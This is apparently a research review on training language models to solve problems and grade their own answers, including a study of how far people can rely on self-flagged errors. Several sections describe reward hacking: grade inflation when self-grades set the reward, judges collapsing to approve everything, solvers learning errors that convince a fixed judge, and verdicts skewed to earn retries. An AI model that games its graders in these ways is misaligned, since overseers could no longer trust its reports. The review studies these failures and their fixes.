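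The first term makes approved answers more likely. The second makes the judge more lenient towards answers the model already gives.

Suppose a solver is right half the time, and its judge approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The average reward is 0.60. Raising solving accuracy to 75% would increase the reward to 0.75, but so would approving 60% of wrong answers with no change in solving accuracy. Training would therefore reward the more lenient judging as much as the better solving.

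GRPO treats each reward as a fixed number, so an update to the answer's tokens omits the second term. The update can still make the judge more lenient as a side effect, because it changes weights that the judge uses. If training also rewards the tokens of approving verdicts, it pushes the judge towards leniency directly.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) isolated the effect of using a model's own grades as its reward. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, did a task and then graded their own work. The reward was this grade in one condition and an external score in another, where the models still graded themselves.

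On one-sentence news summaries, models' average grade for their own work exceeded the external score by 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the grade was the reward, and by 0.55 when it was not. Llama-3.1-8B's reward rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed near 0.05. A version trained on the external score, without grading itself, reached an external score of about 0.20. The incentive accounts for the difference between 0.92 and 0.55, but the 0.55 is harder to interpret because the external score measured overlap with a reference summary, and even good summaries rarely score close to 1.

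Inflated grades did not always replace learning. Mistral-7B still got 75% of single-digit arithmetic problems right while overstating its grades.

### Collapse into universal approval

*Soft-SVeRL*, from the AI company Cohere, studies the problem in a task with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". Another model, DeepSeek-R1, turns each prompt into a checklist of $K$ yes-or-no questions. The judge answers each question, and the basic reward is the share of items it approves:

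$$R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k, \qquad v_k \in \{0, 1\}$$

An answer that meets two of three requirements earns 2/3. The self-judging version reduces this partial credit but still gives 1 to an answer that meets all three.

When Command R7B, a 7-billion-weight model, judged its own answers during training without safeguards, its score on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps, while its measured reward rose. IFEval is a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check.

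They give two causes for this always-yes collapse. One is that solving and judging share the same biases, so the judge may be most overconfident about the answers the model most readily produces. The other is that solving and judging share weights, so training can raise the reward by making the judge more lenient, without improving the answers. Once the judge approves almost everything, good and bad answers earn nearly the same reward, which gives the model little to learn from.

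The researchers added three stabilisers:

- **Labelled examples:** The model also practises judging answers with known labels.
- **Replayed examples:** It practises on its own recent answers, using its repeated verdicts as labels. An item counts as met if at least 75% of the verdicts approve it and as failed if at most 37.5% do. Items in between are left out.
- **A penalty on approvals:** When an answer fails the checklist overall, training discourages the "yes" verdicts it received.

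The combined objective is

$$J = J_{\text{solve}} + \lambda_v J_{\text{judge}} - \lambda_p J_{\text{approve}},$$

where $\lambda_v$ and $\lambda_p$ set the strength of the judging practice and the penalty.

With labelled examples, the penalty and three verdicts per item, the model scored 74.77% after 100 steps. Weakening the penalty raised this to 75.56%, adding replayed examples to 76.27%, and using eight verdicts to 77.02%. With only 541 test prompts, the individual gains could be due to chance. Every version also used labelled examples, so the results don't show whether the other two stabilisers would work without them.

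The table compares these results with those for separate judges. All used DeepSeek-R1's checklists, except the rule-based program, which checked the true requirements.

| Judge during training | Steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0 | 73.89% |
| The model itself, no stabilisers | 400 | 55.1% |
| The model itself, all stabilisers | 100 | 77.02% |
| The starting model | 200 | 73.83% |
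| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.41% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.00% |
| Rule-based program | 200 | 87.20% |

Using the starting model as a separate judge produced neither a gain nor a collapse. This suggests that weak judgment can explain the lack of progress, but that the large fall also required the judge to change during training. The comparison is uncertain because the training runs differed in length, and 100 steps are too few to show that the stabilisers would prevent a collapse seen at step 400.

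### Wrong answers that convince the judge

A solver can also exploit a judge that never changes, by learning to make errors that the judge accepts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics to prefer answers it had approved over answers it had rejected. A compact answer format suppressed its reasoning and kept its accuracy low. After two rounds, the model approved 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

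To tell whether the judge had become more lenient or the errors more convincing, Zhou had the original model judge wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier errors and 89% of the later ones. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges, which accepted an answer only if all of them approved it, also accepted more of the later errors (55%, up from 44%).

The possible inflation depends on how often the solver is wrong. If its accuracy is $a$, the approval rate exceeds accuracy by

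$$(1-a)(1-\mathrm{TNR}) - a(1-\mathrm{TPR}) \le 1-a.$$

At 20% accuracy the excess can reach 80 points, and Zhou measured about 74. At 90% accuracy it can't exceed 10.

The judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when asked to recompute the answer. Making it write down its own answer before comparing cut this to 1.2%. When Zhou rewarded only answers that matched the judge's independent solution, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers during the tests. This method prevented inflation, but solving accuracy hardly changed.

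This worked because the judge could solve 93% of the problems when it was allowed to reason. The medical-image models that Jin and colleagues tested mostly repeated their errors when they answered a question again, so an independent attempt would have protected them much less.

### Rewards for agreement

A model can also reward itself without writing verdicts. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, sampled 32 answers to each math problem and rewarded those that matched the most common one. This can work because a majority vote is usually more accurate than a single answer.

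Using a model's own verdicts as its reward strengthens errors that the model makes often. Suppose the correct answer is 12, but five of eight samples give 17 and three give 12. If the model judges the 17s correct and the 12s wrong, GRPO gives the wrong answers an advantage of about +0.77 and the right ones about −1.29.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarded when its sampled answers agreed with each other, roughly doubled its average accuracy on three held-out competition sets at its peak. When trained on two of the three problem collections, it matched the accuracy it reached with true labels. On the third, DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By step 1,200 it gave the answer 1 to every problem, surrounded by incoherent text, which earned the maximum reward because all the samples agreed.

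Small training sets seem to protect against this. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, cites an earlier finding that training on 128 or fewer problems was stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. To explain it, Ding models the log-odds of one of two answers to problem $i$ as

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v.$$

Here $u_i$ is specific to the problem, $v$ is a bias shared by all problems, such as a preference for a particular number, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the sharing. With $N$ problems, each $u_i$ gets only $1/N$ of the training, while every problem contributes to $v$. More problems therefore slow the process by which each settles on its own answer, giving the shared bias longer to grow. The critical number of problems is about

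$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln[F^*/F(a)]},$$

where $\delta$ is the initial size of the shared bias. $F(a)$ is the average push towards a problem's majority answer at the model's initial confidence $a$, and $F^*$ is the largest such push. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts the critical number to roughly a quarter, while a more confident starting model tolerates more problems. In a small network trained on its own majority votes, removing the shared bias prevented collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back. Ding's formula explains the pattern better than it predicts particular cases, since predictions for the network underestimated how often it collapsed.

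*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that every method it tested that relied on the model's own confidence or agreement eventually failed, whatever the training settings, because such rewards amplify the answers the model already prefers.

### Training a judge alongside the solver

A wrong majority answer does less harm when the model's errors vary. If three of eight samples agree on a wrong answer and the other five each give a different wrong answer, those five still correctly get no reward. As the samples become more alike, more of them are rewarded for the same error. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this the consensus trap. In one model trained by majority vote, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%, while the accuracy of the majority answer stayed at only about 70%.

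Their method trains one model to judge as well as solve:

1. The model samples 32 solutions to a problem and finds the most common answer.
2. It judges up to eight solutions that reach this answer. Training drops the problem unless more than half pass.
3. The model earns a reward for accepting solutions with the majority answer and rejecting a solution with the rarest answer, in equal numbers.
4. When it rejects a solution, it tries again and earns a reward if the new answer matches the majority.

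The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests and one science test. The first three columns of scores are for first attempts.

| Model | Untrained | Majority vote | CoVerRL | CoVerRL after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.4% | 33.1% | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.8% | 30.0% | 33.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7% | 41.1% | 43.8% | 45.8% |

Judging also improved during training. The smallest model went from catching about 22% of errors to nearly 50%, while wrongly rejecting only about 5% of right answers. This raised its balanced accuracy from roughly 59% to 73%.

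After training, Qwen2.5-7B was still too lenient when judging answers to hard problems. It solved 14.6% of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt, and 58.8% of its verdicts were right. If it had rejected every answer, about 85% of its verdicts would have been right.

A judge trained on majority votes can also collapse in the opposite direction and reject nearly everything. This happened when Pan and colleagues combined majority voting with an earlier method that did not balance accepted and rejected examples, and final accuracy fell from about 45% to almost zero. The earlier method also used a different training algorithm, so the imbalance may not be the only cause.

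CoVerRL's training made only two passes over its problem set. Shafayat and colleagues saw majority-vote training collapse on similar problems only after more than two passes, so it is unclear whether CoVerRL's added judge prevents collapse or only delays it.

### A plateau below true labels

Self-training can fall short even when it doesn't collapse. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) used puzzles in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver must work out which. Gemma 3 models judged each of their answers several times and were then trained to prefer approved answers over rejected ones. The training data stayed fixed during each round, so a model could not raise its reward by changing its verdicts partway through.

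The table compares this with training on true labels. The small puzzles had two or three people, the larger ones had four or five, and the test puzzles had up to eight.

| Model | Training | Own verdicts | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B (untrained 7.8%) | Small puzzles | 8.4% | 12.5% |
| 4B (untrained 31.0%) | Small puzzles | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| 4B | Small, then larger puzzles | 44.8% | 53.3% |
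| 12B (untrained 47.5%) | Small puzzles | 51.1% | 53.6% |

On the small puzzles, the 4B model scored 40.7%, 43.3% and 44.1% after one, two and three rounds of self-training, so each additional round helped less. These scores use the best of several approval thresholds, so they may slightly overstate the method's benefit. Self-training barely changed the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right. The model became more likely to give correct answers it could already find, but it didn't solve many new puzzles.

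The 12B model reached 52.8% when it revised rejected answers and trained on the improved versions. This was its closest result to training on true labels, within 0.8 points, so the plateau depends on how well a model can judge and correct itself. The same procedure did not help the 1B model.

### Where the independent information comes from

Soft-SVeRL gets its outside information from the labelled examples and DeepSeek-R1's checklists. The replayed examples and the penalty rely on the model's own verdicts, so they can restrain leniency but can't reveal an error that the model consistently approves. Performance depends heavily on the checklists. With GPT-OSS-20B as judge, replacing DeepSeek-R1's checklists with the starting model's own lowered the IFEval score from 82.41% to 75.07%, only about a point above the untrained model. Checklists of the true requirements gave a score of 85.90%.

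Shafayat and colleagues kept most of the gain by using true labels for 1% of the DAPO problems to decide when to stop training. They also stabilised training without any true labels by using the starting model's majority answers as fixed labels. These labels add no outside knowledge, but they can't drift with the model. Training on the third of problems where the starting model's answers agreed most also avoided collapse for three passes, probably because the majority answers were more often right on those problems.

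CoVerRL has no true labels either. Its judge probably learns from problems where the majority is right and applies what it learned to problems where the majority is wrong. When Pan and colleagues stopped training the judge, the smallest model's average first-attempt accuracy fell from 36.9% to 33.4%, about the same as with majority voting alone.

On the logic puzzles, the 4B model reached 53.3% when it trained first on its own verdicts for small puzzles and then on true labels for larger ones, the same score as with true labels for both. With true labels first and its own verdicts second, it reached only 48.0%. This may be because true labels matter most on harder puzzles, where the model's verdicts are less reliable, or because it helps to use true labels last. A round of self-training followed by a round of true labels, both on small puzzles, reached 53.2%, which favors the second explanation.

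## Can one network be trained to solve and check well?

One network can learn to solve problems and judge its own answers at the same time. In models with up to 8 billion weights, training on judging as well usually kept solving accuracy the same or raised it slightly, and several models became much better at detecting their own errors. Some of the reported gains in judging are smaller than they look, because a judge that gave every answer the same verdict would score about as well.

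In these methods, a program with the right answer or a separately trained judge grades the model's verdicts, so the model can't raise its reward just by approving more answers, as it can when its own verdicts set the reward. The model also learns to give full verdicts or critiques rather than only a numeric confidence.

### Ways to combine the two tasks

The most direct way to train one network to solve and check is to include both tasks in the same update. *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025, not the 2026 study with almost the same title) does this with a method called RISE. At each step, the model answers 1,024 problems eight times each. It then writes a critique of 128 of those answers and predicts the score that a grading program gave each one. A single update rewards both correct answers and correct predictions.

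GRPO-Verif, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) present in *From Solving to Verifying*, has the model judge every answer and gives judging a fixed weight in the objective:

$$J = J_{\text{solve}} + \alpha J_{\text{judge}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.2$$

*Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also mixes solving and judging in training, but the model practises judging only on its recent answers, since older ones no longer resemble its current work. A correct verdict earns more when it is the rarer one for that problem. If $G_c$ of a problem's $G$ sampled answers are right and $G_i$ are wrong, accepting a right answer earns $2G_i/G$ and rejecting a wrong one earns $2G_c/G$. With six right answers out of eight, these rewards are 0.5 and 1.5. Approving all eight answers then earns 3 points in total, as does rejecting all eight, while judging every answer correctly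 earns 6.

The published formulas seem to undo most of this weighting. GRPO compares several verdicts on the same answer and divides their rewards by the standard deviation, which cancels any factor they share. The weighting then acts only as a filter, because the factor is zero when the sampled answers are all right or all wrong. This filter may be why Zhang and colleagues found that the weighted reward worked better than a plain one.

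A second approach trains the model on both tasks in one conversation. In *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), the model answers a problem, judges its answer, and tries again only if it judged the answer wrong. Training rewards each answer and each verdict separately.

*Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) goes further by training a model to write a short critique after every step of its reasoning. The model first imitates 5,056 examples with critiques by GPT-5, and then learns by GRPO. The critique reward depends only on whether the last critique judges the final answer correctly, and it applies only to critique tokens.

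Chen and colleagues' alternating phases keep the tasks apart in time, and each judging phase uses answers from the solving phase just before it.

### Gains in solving and judging

The table shows accuracy in percent. For solving, the first number comes from solving-only training and the second from joint training. For judging, the first number comes from the solving-only model in RISE and GRPO-Verif, from the untrained model in Zhang and colleagues' method and PAG, and from training without the critique reward in Stepwise Think-Critique. The last column shows the score from giving every answer the same verdict, using whichever verdict scores higher.

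| Method | Model | Solving | Judging own answers | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.0 → 24.4 | 26.8 → 74.5 | 75.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5 → 33.5 | 35.8 → 74.3 | 66.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7 → 42.9 | 46.6 → 69.2 | 57.1 |
| GRPO-Verif | Qwen2.5-3B | 38.4 → 38.5 | 32.9 → 37.1 | 61.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.0 → 43.8 | 73.2 → 87.2 | 83.6 |
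| | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.9 → 56.6 | 38.0 → 56.7 | 57.0 |
| PAG (first attempts) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61.6 → 62.2 | 30.3 → 81.7 | 62.2 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 34.7 → 36.3 | 47.5 → 90.7 | 80.3 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 32.4 → 35.1 | – | – |
| Stepwise Think-Critique | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | – | 58.5 → 66.2 (balanced) | 50.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, alternating | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2 → 22.7 | – | – |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5 → 29.4 | – | – |
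| | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9 → 40.3 | – | – |

Solving accuracy rose in all twelve comparisons. Many of the gains are small enough that they could be due to chance, but if practice at judging generally reduced solving ability, some of these models should have lost accuracy.

RISE has the largest reported gain in judging accuracy, a 2.8-fold increase for its 1.5-billion-weight model. On every benchmark, the version of that model trained only to solve problems was about as accurate at judging as at solving, as expected of a judge that accepts nearly every answer. After joint training, the model's average judging accuracy was still no higher than if it had rejected every answer. But it did show real skill on the MATH benchmark, where it solved 55% of problems and judged 76% of its answers correctly, compared with at most 55% for giving the same verdict every time.

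The largest RISE model learned to detect errors on the AIME competition problems. Its counterpart trained only to solve was wrong on 88% of them and correctly judged only 22% of its answers, so it can have detected at most a quarter of its errors. The RISE model was wrong on 87.5% and correctly judged 75% of its answers, so it must have detected at least 71% of its errors. These figures don't show how many right answers it accepted. Part of the gain may come from learning the scoring scale, because a verdict counted as correct only if it matched the program's exact score, and wrong and missing answers got different scores.

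GRPO-Verif's gain is much less convincing. Its judging score is close to its solving score on all four benchmarks (60.7% and 63.2% on MATH, for example), so the model may be accepting almost every answer. Most of the average gain comes from one small competition set, AMC, where the judging score rose from 25% to 40%. The average judging score on the other three benchmarks rose by less than a percentage point.

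Zhang and colleagues report both accuracy and F1 scores, which together imply that their models remained lenient towards their own answers. The 7-billion-weight model accepted almost all its right answers on MATH but detected only about a quarter of its errors. The smaller model detected about a fifth of its errors on AIME problems.

Even so, their verdicts were useful in a vote among 16 answers. Each answer counted as one vote plus a bonus proportional to the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was right. This beat a plain majority vote by an average of 0.8 points in the larger model and 3.4 in the smaller. A lenient judge can help because it may give a wrong answer a lower probability of "Yes" than a right one, even when its verdict on both is "Yes".

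PAG produced the best-documented judges. On MATH problems, its 7-billion-weight model accepted 94% of its right answers and detected 76% of its errors, and the 1.5-billion-weight model accepted 91% and detected 66%. Comparing them with the untrained models exaggerates the improvement. Before this training, the smaller model accepted 53% of right answers and detected 4% of errors, which is worse than tossing a coin, so it must often have failed to give a usable verdict.

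The skill also carried over to solutions written by others. On a set of mathematical solutions from RewardBench, a standard test of judges, the 7-billion-weight model scored 86.6%, up from 37.8%. Revising the answers it rejected raised its average solving accuracy from 36.3% to 38.3%.

The critique reward in Stepwise Think-Critique raised error detection from 21% to 43%, while acceptance of right answers fell from 96% to 90%. The model still misses many errors. In one solution, it approved the statement that 3 megaparsecs equal 3,000 parsecs, when the right number is 3 million.

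Writing critiques did not help this model solve problems. The same weights solved 48.5% of problems when the prompt asked for reasoning alone and 48.4% when it also asked for critiques. The critiques do show a reader where the reasoning may have gone wrong. Xu and colleagues compared the model's solving only with that of its earlier versions, so their results don't show whether the critique reward itself affected solving.

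### Mixed updates or alternating phases

Chen and colleagues tried three schedules: mixed updates, alternating phases, and 400 steps of judging followed by 600 of solving. The table gives the average solving accuracy after each schedule.

| Model | Solving only | Both in every update | Judging first, then solving | Alternating phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.1% | 21.6% | 22.7% |
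| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 28.5% | 29.1% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 37.2% | 38.7% | 40.3% |

Alternating did best at every model size. The largest model's loss from mixed updates came mostly from two small benchmarks, AMC (down 6.1 points) and AIME25 (down 8.3). It gained about 2.6 points on each of two much larger benchmarks, MATH500 and OlympiadBench.

RISE, by contrast, mixed the tasks in every update, and its 7-billion-weight model gained 1.2 points. As Liu and colleagues raised the number of judging prompts from an eighth of the number of solving prompts to an equal number, judging kept improving, while solving dipped slightly and then recovered. Mixing therefore does not always hurt, and Chen and colleagues may have got their result because of their settings or by chance. They compared the schedules only on solving, so it is unclear which one produces the better judge.

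Judging practice works best when it uses recent answers from the model being trained. Liu and colleagues tested a version of RISE in which the judging prompts came from a finished solving-only model instead of the model in training. This version solved problems about as well as standard RISE but judged its own answers much less accurately. Alternating phases and mixed updates both provide recent answers, so this result doesn't favour one over the other.

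### How one task's reward can distort the other

Joint training can fail if the model's verdicts on its own answers earn reward for what happens afterwards. PAG normally rewards each verdict only for being right. When Jiang and colleagues let rewards from later turns count towards earlier ones, the model learned to call every answer wrong, because a rejection gives it another attempt and so another chance of reward.

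Suppose the model is 80% sure that its answer is right, and a second attempt would earn 0.75 on average. Accepting the answer earns 0.8 on average for the verdict. Rejecting it earns 0.2 for the verdict plus 0.75 for the second attempt, or 0.95. In general, if $c$ is the chance that the answer is right and $m$ the expected reward from another attempt, rejecting pays more whenever

$$m > 2c - 1.$$

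The tiny networks that Yu and colleagues trained only to solve drifted the other way, towards accepting everything, because rejecting a correct step could use up their limited attempts. In both cases the verdict became a means of getting reward, and the direction of the bias depended on whether another attempt made reward less or more likely.

A combined reward can introduce a milder bias. *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) has the model write its solution and verdict in a single response to save training time. A correct answer earns 1 if the model judges it correct and 0.5 if it judges it wrong. A wrong answer earns 0.25 if the model judges it wrong and 0 if it judges it correct.

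If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the model earns an average reward of $p$ for calling it right and $0.5p + 0.25(1-p)$ for calling it wrong. Calling it right therefore earns more whenever $p$ exceeds one third. A model that maximised this reward would call an answer right even when its estimated chance of being wrong was nearly two thirds, so users could not take "right" to mean "probably right". Pan and colleagues still report better solving and self-judging than earlier methods at three model sizes, in 51% to 71% of the training time.

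### DeepSeekMath-V2

The largest published example of joint training is DeepSeekMath-V2, DeepSeek's model for writing mathematical proofs, released in November 2025 (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). A program can compare a final number with a reference answer, but it can't grade a proof written in ordinary language, so the researchers first had to train a judge.

They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, generated proofs with an earlier model, and had mathematicians score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, one with minor errors or gaps scores 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scores 0. The judge, which they call the verifier, writes an analysis of a proof's flaws and then predicts its score. If the experts' score is $s$ and the prediction is $s'$, the verifier's reward is

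$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

Because this reward does not cover the analysis, a verifier could be rewarded for giving a flawed proof the right score even if it criticised steps that were fine. The researchers therefore had experts rate the verifier's analyses and trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, to check whether the flaws in an analysis exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so that a right score backed by invented flaws would receive little or no reward. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. However, these ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to raise them.

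The solver then trained on the verifier's scores. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call its proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers responded by rewarding the self-analysis too:

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

$R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $R_{\text{score}}$ measures how close the solver's own score is to the verifier's, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the rating of the self-analysis. A response in the wrong format gets zero reward. The table shows the rewards for different responses.

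| Proof | Self-analysis | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Calls it perfect, with sound reasons | 1.00 |
| Perfect | Calls it fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Minor gaps | Identifies the gaps | 0.62 |
| Minor gaps | Calls it perfect | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| Fatally flawed | Identifies the flaw | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Calls it perfect | 0 |

A solver that correctly reports a fatal error receives a reward of 0.24, and one that falsely claims success receives nothing. If a proof is either perfect or fatally flawed and the analysis is sound, calling it perfect gives a higher expected reward only when its chance of being perfect exceeds one half, compared with one third in FABSVer. Giving up on the proof and admitting it never gives a higher reward on average than an honest attempt. The highest reward requires a perfect proof, which also encourages the solver to find and repair flaws before it finishes.

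As the solver improved, its errors became harder for the verifier to find. The researchers kept the verifier useful by running it many times on each new proof and having the meta-verifier check the flaws it reported. If enough analyses with the lowest score held up, they labelled the proof with that score. If no reported flaw held up, they labelled it correct. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling. The researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments.

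In each round, the researchers trained judging first, then trained the solver starting from the judge's weights. A separate copy of the judge set the solver's rewards, so the solver could not raise its score by judging more leniently. Before the next round, the researchers combined both abilities in one model by training it on selected examples of its own output.

For the hardest problems, the final model checked its own proofs. It wrote 64, analysed each one 64 times, and rewrote the best ones in response to the criticisms. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 analyses, up to a maximum of 16 times.

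| Test | Who marked the proofs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | Experts | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Experts | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate competition) | Experts | 118 of 120 points; the best human scored 90 |
| IMO-ProofBench | DeepSeek's experts | Ahead of Google DeepMind's olympiad system on the basic half, behind or close to it on the advanced half |
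| 91 in-house problems | The system's own verifier | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects |
| 31 problems proposed for the 2024 Olympiad | The system's own verifier | Scores rose with repeated self-judging and revision |

The first two results are at gold-medal level. The last two are weaker evidence because the solver, unlike its competitors, had been trained to satisfy this kind of verifier. Such training can make errors more convincing without improving the answers, as Zhou found when a small model learned to satisfy a fixed judge.

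The expert-marked competitions also provide some evidence about self-judging. On the problems it did not fully solve, the model usually identified the real flaws in its proofs, and the proofs that experts accepted in full had passed all 64 of its own analyses. But the model fully solved all but four of the 24 problems, so there were few errors to detect. The results also do not show how the self-analysis reward affected solving, because Shao and colleagues do not compare the model with one trained on proof scores alone.

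### Larger models, other subjects and later training

The direct comparisons with solving-only training use models with at most 8 billion weights. DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that a much larger model can learn both tasks, but without a solving-only version for comparison, a small loss in solving ability could go unnoticed. The effect on solving could also differ at that size, since the one clear loss in Chen and colleagues' comparison occurred in their largest model.

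All these experiments use mathematics. Most rely on a program that compares the final answer with a known correct one, which Jiang and colleagues list as a limit of their method. Proofs have no final answer to compare, but mathematicians can usually agree on whether a step follows. Experts may disagree about what counts as a flaw in an essay or a business plan, so the verdicts used as labels would be less reliable. DeepSeek's approach might still help where confirming a criticism is easier than finding one, but these studies didn't test it outside mathematics.

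It is also unclear whether a network keeps its judging ability when later training rewards only solving. Chen and colleagues trained models first to judge and then only to solve, but their comparison covers only how well the models solved problems afterward. The vision-language judge in *LLaVA-Critic-R1* lost about three quarters of its gain in judging when it was then trained only on solving.

A developer who adds a solving-only stage to a jointly trained model should therefore test the model's judging again. Continuing to alternate the two tasks until the end of training would avoid the problem, but it would require generating and marking verdicts throughout.

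## How far can people rely on a model to flag its own errors?

A model's warnings can help people decide which answers to check first, but the lack of a warning is weak evidence that an answer is right. Training can make a model flag more of the errors it detects, but people usually need a check from outside the model to find errors it doesn't detect.

### What a flag is worth

The worked example of the generator-verifier gap used a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and detects 50% of errors. When the solver is right 60% of the time, this judge flags 200 wrong answers and 60 right ones out of every 1,000, so 77% of its flags are correct. 27% of the answers it doesn't flag are wrong. The table repeats the calculation for better solvers with the same judging ability.

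| Solving accuracy | Flags per 1,000 answers | Justified flags | Wrong answers among the unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 260 | 77% | 27% |
| 80% | 180 | 56% | 12% |
| 95% | 120 | 21% | 3% |
| 99% | 104 | 5% | 0.6% |

For a solver with accuracy $p$, the share of justified flags is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\mathrm{TNR}}{(1-p)\,\mathrm{TNR} + p\,(1-\mathrm{TPR})}.$$

As solving improves, the judge has fewer errors to find and more right answers to flag by mistake. If it detects half the errors and accepts 90% of right answers, about four in five of its flags are false alarms when 95% of answers are right, and a person who has followed up a dozen flags may well stop reading them. To keep 77% of its flags justified at that accuracy while still detecting half the errors, the judge would have to accept 99.2% of right answers.

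Each flag is still as informative as before. The judge flags wrong answers five times as often as right ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of an error by five whatever the solver's accuracy. At 95% accuracy, a flag raises those odds from 1 wrong answer for every 19 right ones to 5 for every 19, a 21% chance of an error. A flagged answer is then about seven times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, compared with about three times at 60% accuracy.

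Whether to check a flagged answer therefore depends on how much harm an error would do. If the model solves 95% of problems correctly and a check always reveals an error, checking a flagged answer is worthwhile when missing an error would be more than about five times as bad as having to do the check. For an unflagged answer, missing an error would have to be about 35 times as bad. Small error rates also add up. If errors are independent, 50 unflagged answers have about a 76% chance of including at least one wrong one.

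These figures are probably too optimistic for strong solvers, whose errors are harder to detect. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, one judge detected only 17% of a strong solver's errors. If the judge in the table did the same at 95% solving accuracy, 8% of its flags would be correct, and 4.6% of the unflagged answers would be wrong, only slightly below the 5% error rate without a judge.

### How often current models guess

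A model can flag a possible error by refusing to answer, but training it only to solve problems tends to make refusals rarer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often models guess when they could refuse, using a test described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). A model answers difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software, without any tools. The prompt instructs it to answer only if it is confident and states that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. A second model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

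Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, defines the hallucination rate, or guess rate, as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

The denominator of the guess rate excludes questions the model answered correctly. A guess rate of 50% therefore means the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it did not answer correctly, not that half of its answers were wrong.

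In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported guess rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum reasoning effort and the Gemini models at high effort.

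For three of these models, the published scores imply how many answers were right and wrong. The last column leaves out partially correct answers.

| Model | Guess rate | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 4% |

The model with the lowest guess rate is not always the most useful. Per 100 questions, Carbon gives about ten more right answers than Argon and two to three more wrong ones. Argon is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a right answer does good.

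A low guess rate also doesn't prove good judgment, since a model that refused every question would score 0%. The test doesn't show what a model would have answered if it had not refused, so Argon may have fewer right answers than Carbon because it lacks the knowledge or because it declines questions it could have answered.

The rate can depend heavily on the version of the test. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported 15% for Argon on the previous version, nearly four times its current rate, while GPT-6 Astra's rate only moved from 51% on that version to 50% on the new one. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says the new version has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000. The company removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. It warns against comparing scores across versions.

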